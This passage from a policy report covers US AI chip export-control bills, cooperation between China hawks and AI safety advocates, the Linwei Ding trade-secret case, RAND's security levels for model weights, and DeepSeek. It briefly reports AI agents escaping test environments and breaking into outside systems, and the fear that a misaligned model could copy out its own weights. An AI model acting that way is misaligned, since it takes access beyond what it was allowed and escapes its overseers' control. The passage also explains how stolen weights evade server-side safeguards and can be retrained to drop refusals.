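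BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The law firm WilmerHale took this as a sign of disagreement within the administration in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The firm also pointed out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because officials thought they needed a new law to regulate rented computing power.

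BIS now claims that its October 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, because it forbade exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocked BIS for discovering a ban that nobody had noticed. A company could reasonably challenge the rule in court, and a later administration could withdraw it, so hawks have good reason to want Congress to put the same limits in a statute.

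### Sponsors, votes and concessions

Banks and Warren recruited Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto as original co-sponsors of their Senate bill. Only Republicans introduced the House version, but BillTrack50 lists Democrats Gregory Meeks, Brad Sherman and Sydney Kamlager-Dove among its later co-sponsors. Huizenga, a Republican, and Foster, a Democrat, worked together on the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced versions of all three bills, and its votes on the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act were nearly unanimous.

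The defense bill was far more divisive. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version in July by only 216-212. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill 18-9, but a 14 July vote to start debate in the full Senate went 50-46, short of the 60 votes needed. The chip measures were in a manager's amendment to that bill, so they had little momentum from the Senate floor and depended on what leaders would accept in private talks.

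Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, both supported adding chip restrictions. Jeffries was in line to become Speaker on 3 January because Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections. Republicans who wanted to write the law themselves therefore had a reason to finish it in December, and Nvidia could not expect a friendlier Congress if it delayed the bills.

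The White House helped shape the measures without endorsing them. Mast said on 9 November that the White House had added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act on Chinese access to overseas data centres, and officials gave technical feedback on the MATCH Act, The Korea Times reported. Banks said his bill supported the president's policy, since Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. This framing made the bill easier for Republicans to vote for, but it also meant accepting that H200 sales could continue under review. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, wanted to ban all AI chip exports to China, according to Lawfare.

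### The case for a defense bill without them

Opponents in January mainly defended the president's authority. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reported that the conservative activist Laura Loomer had warned that Jeffries could use the AI Overwatch Act to "greenlight" sales to China if Democrats won the House. She misread the bill, which would let Congress delay or block a licence but not issue one. She also complained, correctly, that Congress would gain power at Trump's expense, which was much of the bill's purpose.

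In late September Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to press Congress to drop or change the provisions, according to a Politico report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They argued that overly broad limits would speed up China's own chip development and reduce American companies' sales.

In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, cited Huawei's recent gains, the industry's doubts about tracking, and a historical precedent, the satellite controls of 1998. Congress had used that year's defense bill to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, after allegations that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. European manufacturers then won customers by advertising satellites without American parts, and Congress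 relaxed the controls in the defense act for 2013.

The comparison is serious, because Congress was again legislating on China in a defense bill during a scandal. But a buyer in 1999 could get a comparable satellite from Europe, while Chinese companies in 2026 cannot get enough comparable chips from Huawei. The precedent is more worrying for the MATCH Act, since over a decade or so foreign toolmakers may try to do without American parts and software.

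### Why it got further than the 2025 attempt

The scandal only partly explains the bills' progress. The Senate's draft included all three by mid-July, more than three months before the Times report. They had also been through a House committee, whereas in 2025 the GAIN AI Act was only in the Senate's defense bill. The White House had opposed the GAIN AI Act, but this time its officials helped with the drafting, and the ban on the best chips matched what Trump had already said he wanted.

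Huang's troubles probably mattered most in November, during the final negotiations. His access to Trump had been Nvidia's great advantage in 2025, but after Trump intervened to save Huang's job, any Republican who removed the chip measures would have seemed to be doing Nvidia a favour. The company began to signal that it could support some export limits. It also had less to lose, having told investors not to expect any revenue from China, though it had still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold in the region in the three months to October.

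## How hawks and safety advocates came to work together

Some of the groups that lobbied for the chip bills worry less about China than about AI itself. They support export controls because they expect a large American lead to leave time to make AI safe, and because governments can count chips. China hawks mostly want the lead for its own sake. The two camps have backed the same bills despite this difference, and they share some staff and research.

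### The lead-time argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that if American and Chinese developers were equally advanced, the United States would have to worry both that China would build something unsafe and that it would use AI to dominate others. With a two-year lead, he said, American companies could perhaps spend six months of it making their own systems safe. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

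Other safety advocates add a hope about future agreements. The full argument has three steps:

1. Export controls widen the American lead, because training takes chips that China cannot make in large enough numbers.
2. With a wider lead, American developers can hold back a model to test and fix it without China overtaking them.
3. Governments can count chips, so if the United States and China ever agree to limit training, each can check whether the other is complying.

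Tencent, like DeepSeek and Alibaba, has complained of a chip shortage. *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called the shortage his most severe problem.

In December 2025 the blog post Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* tried to compare what safety rules and chip sales would each do to the lead. It put American computing power at about ten times China's, which it considered worth one or two years. It estimated that the safety laws under discussion, and the next round after them, would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training. A developer that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could still manage one nearly as large:

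10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

Chip sales could do much more damage. The post used projections for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a science and technology policy think tank. The United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China that year if smuggling stopped, and 10 times as much if it continued at the usual rate. If Washington also let China buy a strong chip, the United States would add about twice as much.

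The comparison is convincing for laws that require tests and disclosure. But Amodei's six months would take far more than 2%, using up a quarter of a two-year lead or half of a one-year lead. The lead in compute may also be bigger than the lead in models. In July 2026 Beijing's Moonshot AI released a model that beat recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI in at least one comparison, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

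The argument's weakest assumption is that American companies would spend the extra time on safety. Export controls do not require them to, and OpenAI and Google would still be competing with each other even if the United States led China. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei himself called for the industry to coordinate its pace.

Counting chips could work as a check because the number of chips limits how large a training run can be. Suppose an agreement capped training at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report a model. An Nvidia H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, one chip running for 100 days does:

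990 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations

Breaking the cap in 100 days would therefore take about 29,000 chips, and it would be hard to hide that many chips and their power supply. Better training methods would let a cheater do more with fewer chips, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap.

The controls could also make this kind of check harder. The better they keep American chips out of China, the more Chinese data centres will run on Huawei chips, which no American tracking scheme covers. Inspectors would then need China's own production records or access to its factories.

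### Which parts hawks accept

Hawks agree that export controls widen America's lead, and many want to track chips to catch smugglers. But a hawk who believes the US is in an AI race with China would use the lead to pull further ahead, and sees little value in an agreement that Beijing might break.

When the Carnegie Endowment (2024) sorted the supporters of different export strategies, it put promoters of international AI safety standards among those who want to use exports as leverage to win concessions. That strategy only works if Washington is willing to relax export controls in return, and hawks such as John Moolenaar have ruled that out.

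Some members of Congress support more modest cooperation. During Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, the AI working group of the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, wrote to President Trump asking him to coordinate more closely with China on testing AI and reporting incidents. The letter also asked for clear consequences for AI-enabled cyber activity against American infrastructure. A hawk could sign the letter without accepting any limit on American AI training.

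### Shared staff, money and arguments

Several of the links between the camps involve one funder, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It distributes much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and treats advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money.

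In 2019 Open Philanthropy provided $55 million to start CSET at Georgetown. The centre's first director, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for the intelligence services. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose report supplied much of the hawks' programme, and later worked in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy has also funded the Institute for Progress, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays fellows to work on technology policy in congressional offices and federal agencies.

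Critics on both left and right think this network has had too much influence. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described "a small army" of effective altruists dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approach AI. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, concern in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing AI narrowed to concern about China, which then led to the chip controls of October 2022.

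The funding is real, but it does not show that the funders chose the recipients' conclusions. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS, for example, criticised Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports. If effective altruists dominated Congress, it would probably have passed some of the testing and safety laws that many of them want.

When safety-minded groups lobby on chips, they usually make the hawks' case. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and Pentagon official, runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation. He supported Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act because, he argued, every advanced chip sold abroad is one the United States cannot use for its own research and growth, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*. Mark Beall, another former Pentagon official, lobbies for the AI Policy Network, which wants Congress to prepare for AGI.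 At a meeting with lawmakers, he warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security, according to an article on Rep. Min's website.

Anthropic makes a similar case. Tarun Chhabra worked at CSET and then on Biden's National Security Council before joining the company. In December 2025, he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Chinese developers were taking trade secrets from American companies to make up for a "deficit in compute" (Chhabra, 2025). In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic called for tighter controls so that democracies could have a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a neck-and-neck race. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the policy.

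Hawks have lobbied in much the same terms without raising the safety groups' concerns. After the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales in 2025, security experts and officials from Trump's first term wrote to Howard Lutnick. They called the decision a strategic misstep that endangered America's "economic and military edge", according to Phenomenal World (2025).

### Nvidia's campaign against "doomers"

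Nvidia used these links to attack the GAIN AI Act, the Republican proposal to put American chip buyers first. As the Senate prepared to vote in September 2025, the company portrayed the bill as the work of "AI doomers", a mocking name for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. The New York Times (2025) reported on the campaign on 9 September. Nvidia also said Biden's worldwide export rule was based on "doomer science fiction", as Gizmodo reported, and accused pundits of feeding Congress fake news about chip supply.

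Republicans who supported the bill were surprised to hear it called a left-wing cause. Banks said on Steve Bannon's podcast that nothing was more "America First" than keeping American chips from the country's enemies. He said Nvidia's opposition made him "very suspicious", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*. His co-sponsors included Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and Democrats Elizabeth Warren, Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons.

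David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) explained that the administration feared it would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American technology. That autumn Sacks attacked the safety camp's funders, whom he called a "doomer industrial complex". According to Fortune (2025), he claimed that Open Philanthropy's money had turned Americans against AI, and cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits. The poll shows that attitudes in the two countries differ, but it does not show why.

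Brian Mast's AI Overwatch Act drew similar attacks in January 2026. Sacks endorsed a post claiming that Amodei and former Obama and Biden staff had secretly orchestrated the bill, according to *Washington Is Divided on AI Chip Exports*. An unnamed White House ally told Axios (2026) that Mast seemed to want to be "Huawei's Employee of the Month". Mast said his job was "not to be a yes-man to David Sacks", nor was it to work for Jensen Huang. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* found that conservative influencers had posted strikingly similar attacks on the bill. Model Republic suspected that someone had paid for the posts but did not prove it.

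Nvidia was partly right about who was lobbying. Groups with safety donors did support the chip bills, and Astral Codex Ten proudly cited a Washington Examiner article that credited effective altruists with some of the strongest ones. But the hawks did not need persuading. The 2021 commission had already proposed tighter controls on chipmaking, and Microsoft backed both Mast's bill and the GAIN AI Act. Mast's committee approved his bill almost unanimously despite the attacks, and White House opposition probably did more to defeat the GAIN AI Act than the "doomer" attacks did.

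Nvidia's lobbying also gave the camps a common opponent. Warren criticised Huang for trying to block the GAIN AI Act and for pushing to override state AI laws, according to the Senate Banking Committee's Democrats.

### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

In 2026 security incidents gave some members of Congress a reason to talk about loss of control without mentioning China. In July an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained access to outside organisations during tests. In September ten House members from both parties called the incidents "warning shots" and asked their leaders to take up AI legislation at once, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

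Six of the ten later joined the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began on 19 November. Its chairs are Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among the 26 other founding members. Including Moran, eight of the 29 founding members were Republicans.

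The caucus plans to endorse bills, brief congressional offices and bring in developers and officials after a serious incident. Lau and colleagues add that the caucus will draw on members' contacts in the intelligence community. A caucus cannot pass legislation, so its influence will depend on what its members do in their committees.

The caucus overlaps only partly with the chip hawks. Bill Foster, the leading Democrat on the bill to track chips, joined, and so did Brad Sherman, a co-sponsor of Mast's bill. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) does not list Mast, Moolenaar or Bill Huizenga, the main House Republicans behind the chip controls, among the founding members. Michael McCaul is also absent, although the three members who chair the older Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus with him all joined. The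 founders' announcement mentions national security and American leadership but not China or chip exports. The caucus is therefore better evidence of support for safety in both parties than of hawks accepting the lead-time argument.

### Disagreement among safety advocates

Some safety advocates think the controls make AI more dangerous. If superintelligence is close, they argue, the world needs a pause, and a pause needs trust between Washington and Beijing. China is unlikely to accept a permanently inferior position, and the further ahead the United States gets, the more it would have to give up in an equal agreement. They point out that the superpowers limited their nuclear missiles only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

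Anthropic answers that a lead of 12 to 24 months would improve the chances of cooperation with China on safety, according to HODL FM. Cold War history gives some support to both Anthropic and its critics. The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons when it agreed with the Soviet Union in 1963 to stop most nuclear tests, but that treaty did not limit either arsenal. A pause on AI would have to limit what each side could build, so the critics' precedent is probably the closer match.

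A related objection is that restricting chip sales to China may speed up American AI development. When chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China may go to an American developer instead. Carson presented this as a benefit of the GAIN AI Act, but anyone who thinks American companies are already moving too fast should see it as a drawback.

China's behaviour also gives critics some support. A July 2026 article in Lawfare argued that a country sprinting towards AGI would not have discouraged its own laboratories from buying the H200. It also cited Beijing's system of reviewing AI models before release. Discouraging H200 purchases is decent evidence that the Chinese government puts independence in chips ahead of having the best models right away, though Chinese companies still applied to buy American chips in very large numbers. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*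 accused Anthropic of ignoring contrary evidence like this.

Others accept the controls but object to calling them AI safety. The researcher Zilan Qian argued that the label harms efforts to work with Chinese experts, who see the controls as aimed at their country. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replied that limiting the spread of powerful AI reduces the danger, but conceded that controls create winners and losers and that Americans should not expect Chinese colleagues to help with them. It added that organisations with no role in export policy can still hold talks with Chinese developers. It also suggested refusing to sell China chips while letting Chinese companies rent computing power under supervision. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access took the opposite approach.

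Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) casts doubt on whether chips will remain a chokepoint, given smuggling and better algorithms. It recommends combining export controls with other limits on training and using powerful models. If that doubt is justified, safety advocates should expect chip controls to give them a few years at most.

The policy writer Anton Leicht has questioned safety advocates' choice of allies, arguing that the advocates should try to reach an understanding with Sacks and others on the technology-friendly right, who had kept control of AI policy for longer than observers expected. Those officials have resisted tighter chip controls, so a deal with them could end the safety camp's cooperation with the hawks. Leicht's advice made more sense before Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, although Trump's appointees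 will still run the agencies that grant export licences.

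## Spying cases and the security of AI laboratories

Export controls do not stop a Chinese company from copying existing American work. China hawks and safety advocates both want AI laboratories to guard their secrets better, and this is probably the issue they disagree about least. The best-known criminal case is against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage. Seven months later the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government.

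### What Linwei Ding took

Ding moved from China to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019 to work on its AI data centres. In May 2022 he began copying internal documents. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he pasted text into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account. He did this for about a year and didn't need to hack anything.

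Within weeks of starting, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He told Google about neither. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan boasted of experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding pitched the company on a stage in Beijing in November 2023, according to The Wire China (2026). While he was in China, an intern swiped Ding's badge at Google's offices to make it look as if he was at work. Google found out about the pitch and locked him out of its network.

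The stolen files described the machines that train Google's models. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The department did not list model weights among the secrets. A competitor could have used the files to design a better data centre, but would still have needed to get the chips and train a model.

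Accounts of how much he took vary. Prosecutors said he moved 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, but called only 105 of them trade secrets. The Justice Department's figure of more than 2,000 pages probably refers to those 105 documents.

His lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets. A company must take reasonable measures to protect a trade secret, they said, and more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of these files. They also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The jury rejected the defense after three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Still, the number of people with access reflects poorly on Google's security.

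### Espionage, theft and smuggling

Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of each of two crimes for each of seven categories of secrets. People often confuse these crimes with chip smuggling, which is a separate offence under export law.

| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | The defendant took a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls | 15 years |
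| Theft of trade secrets | The defendant took a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, knowing this would harm the owner | 10 years |
| Export violation | The defendant deliberately sent controlled goods abroad without a required licence | 20 years |

Before the trial, Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Chhabria refused because the statute does not require sponsorship, Courthouse News reported. It does require that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, the beneficiary can also be the government's agent or a company that it substantially owns, controls or sponsors.

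The prosecutors' best evidence of intent came from late 2023. Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level", and he hoped to work with two state-controlled entities. But the thefts prosecutors described to the jury ended in April 2023, and Chhabria did not think an application that autumn could show what Ding had intended during the thefts. Prosecutors replied that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 as part of the same crime, but Chhabria told them they had not put that theory to the jury. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" at trial.

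Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage on 20 August, but the theft convictions stood. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties and that by late 2023 Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The defense had asked for three months of home confinement. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the standard range as zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too lenient for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

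The hawkish think tank FDD had celebrated the verdict in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), which described Ding as stealing on behalf of the Chinese government. Prosecutors failed to prove that claim. The espionage statute remains usable despite the ruling. In August 2024 the Second Circuit (2024) upheld the conviction of another engineer, Xiaoqing Zheng, for conspiring to commit economic espionage. The Justice Department is appealing Ding's acquittal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says he is appealing his conviction.

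The administration also used sanctions, which do not require a jury verdict. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates, under a 2023 law against trade-secret theft. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

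Chip smugglers buy a product that Nvidia sells openly and send it where the law forbids, so their crime does not involve stealing secrets. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation centred on Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers to hide the shipments' contents and destination. Prosecutors accused others in the network of replacing Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. President Trump cleared H200 sales to China the same day, which made it harder for prosecutors to present the chip as too dangerous for China to have.

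Prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The location tracking that hawks want might catch such schemes, but it would not have helped in Ding's case.

### Why stolen weights worry both camps

Model weights are more valuable than anything Ding took, since one theft could cancel much of the benefit of export controls. RAND (2024), a research organisation that has long advised the Pentagon, cited estimates that OpenAI spent $78 million on training GPT-4 and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The only other thing the thief would need is the model's basic design, which is easier to steal than the weights.

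Safety advocates worry that a stolen model would lose many of its safeguards. Developers keep many of these outside the model, on servers that screen requests, log what users do and block accounts. A thief who runs the weights on other machines bypasses these, and can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot fix a flaw in the stolen copy or switch it off. Many safety advocates also fear that a misaligned model might someday copy its own weights to an outside computer, and some defences against theft would make that harder too.

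Hawks can overstate what a thief gains from a stolen model. Serving it to millions of people takes a lot of chips, so export controls limit its commercial value, and a newer model may overtake it within months. But using it for a cyberattack or a weapons project takes far fewer chips.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from bribing an employee to planting a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It then defined five levels of protection, each based on the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

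| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access records |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, and only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
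| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Near-total isolation of the network that holds the weights |

SL3 is the level meant to stop an employee like Ding, since SL2 is not designed to stop insiders. The experts agreed that insiders were a serious danger. They disagreed much more about what the best state hackers can do, partly because governments rarely reveal attacks by such hackers.

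The limit on outgoing data works because weights are very large and a chatbot's answers are very small. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes, or two million megabytes, and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second:

2,000,000 ÷ 1 = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

A thief would have to use the whole connection for more than three weeks without anyone noticing.

No such limit protects an idea, which a researcher can explain over dinner. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's levels to the methods that make training more efficient. Between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Over a year that comes to:

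2<sup>12/8</sup> ≈ 2.8

Stealing a year's worth of ideas would thus be worth as much as nearly tripling one's compute. The main defence they describe is to divide up knowledge so that few people understand the whole system. At the top two levels, a company might need to shield rooms against eavesdropping, vet staff to government standards and restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to. It might also need government help.

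### Where the laboratories say they stand

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security protections with its Claude Opus 4 model. They comprised more than 100 controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. The company designed them to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers. Shortly before, it had changed its policy so that the standard for these protections no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

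Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale to set security targets for future models. It recommended roughly SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. That July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see sensitive projects, added fingerprint checks and blocked outgoing internet connections by default.

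Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought in July 2026 that most leading developers might already be taking the measures in their lower levels. They inferred this from common industry practice and had not inspected the companies. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the laboratories choose to disclose. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments in 2026. Nobody stole weights in those incidents, but the incidents are a good reason to want independent checks.

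*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn RAND's definition of the top security level into requirements for AI data centres that would still let researchers work productively.

### What Washington has done

In June 2025 John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the top Republican and Democrat on the House Select Committee, introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act with two colleagues. The bill would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to write an "AI security playbook" identifying which parts of an advanced AI system a foreign spy would most want and how to protect them from hackers and insiders. Laboratories would not have to follow this guidance. The agency's AI Security Center, created in 2023, would do the work. The center has published advice with allied governments on running AI systems securely.

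The defense act for fiscal year 2026 went further for companies that sell to the military. It directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, which gives the government leverage only over laboratories that want those contracts.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, tests models and works with developers on security. The administration's AI Action Plan expanded this role. In 2025 CAISI researchers found two flaws in an OpenAI agent that together could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within a day. Such tests help protect users, but they reveal little about how well a company guards its model weights.

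Congress could require a minimum level of security, and many safety advocates would welcome that. The choice is harder for hawks, because strict security slows research and they do not want to delay American companies. Mandatory rules would also give them a reason to support regulating the industry, which many otherwise oppose. A voluntary playbook avoids the conflict for now.

### The China Initiative and foreign-born researchers

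Critics of tighter security often point to the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in November 2018 to pursue Chinese economic espionage. Many of its cases had little to do with spying. In late 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases, only 19 of which included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that covers both of Ding's alleged crimes. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose ties to China. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

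Several cases against academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and the Justice Department dropped its charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. The Biden administration ended the China Initiative the next month. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said he had found no evidence of bias but that the programme had created a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China.

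According to The Wire China, the department wanted cases like Ding's instead. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defense official who studies Chinese espionage, told the publication that Ding had gone on "a marketing spree" with the technology. The comparison is fair, since Ding plainly took the files. But the department again claimed a link to Beijing that it could not prove to the judge.

Suspicion could also drive away people the laboratories need. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had undergraduate degrees from China, slightly more than had them from the United States. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and those who thought about leaving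 did not necessarily go. Still, an engineer who moves to Beijing because of harassment takes American know-how to China legally.

Hawks reply that their target is the Chinese Communist Party and that Beijing created the problem. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and officials can pressure relatives in China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects superintelligence soon, wrote in 2024 that the laboratories were practically handing their secrets to the party. He says OpenAI's personnel staff had called it racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI fired him that April and denies that his complaints about security were the reason.

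The argument from Chinese law applies equally to every Chinese citizen, so it gives little reason to suspect a particular person, though it is a good reason to limit what any one employee can copy. Measures such as limits on software and outgoing data work whatever a thief's nationality, and they would probably have stopped Ding sooner than a background check. He had worked in Silicon Valley for years and became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before he started copying files.

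Many Republicans also want to revive the prosecutions. In September 2024 the House voted 237-180 to re-establish the programme under a new name, but the Senate did not take up the bill. Hawks who favour recruiting skilled immigrants, as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence did, have less reason to support a revival.

Some safety advocates object on different grounds, that a laboratory sealed against spies can also hide its failures. If only a few people understand a system, fewer can notice that it is dangerous, and those who do may fear prosecution for speaking up. Tight limits on access also hinder researchers who study a model's weights to find out what it has learned. RAND's levels do include outside review. SL2 requires external security reviews, and SL3 adds expert teams who see the design and code, but these teams look for ways to break in and do not test whether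 the model is safe.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI employees who tell the authorities about security lapses that could let a foreign power steal the technology, or about risks to public safety. Josh Hawley was among its first co-sponsors.

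## Restrictions on DeepSeek and other Chinese models

China hawks want to keep Chinese AI models out of the United States, as well as American chips and secrets out of China. So far they have succeeded mainly inside the government. Federal agencies may no longer buy or use products from DeepSeek, whose R1 model alarmed Washington in January 2025. Private companies and individuals may still use any Chinese model, and many do because several of the best are cheap to use and free to download.

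### The release of R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 roughly matched o1, a leading OpenAI reasoning model, in mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights, and its free app reached the top of Apple's American chart within a week. On 27 January Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips.

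Much of the shock came from a reported training cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek had calculated that figure for V3, the model from which it made R1, by multiplying the hours of chip time by an assumed rental price:

2,788,000 hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

As DeepSeek acknowledged, this left out its earlier research and experiments. It also left out the extra training that turned V3 into R1. American security agencies later objected that it also left out the cost of data taken from American models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

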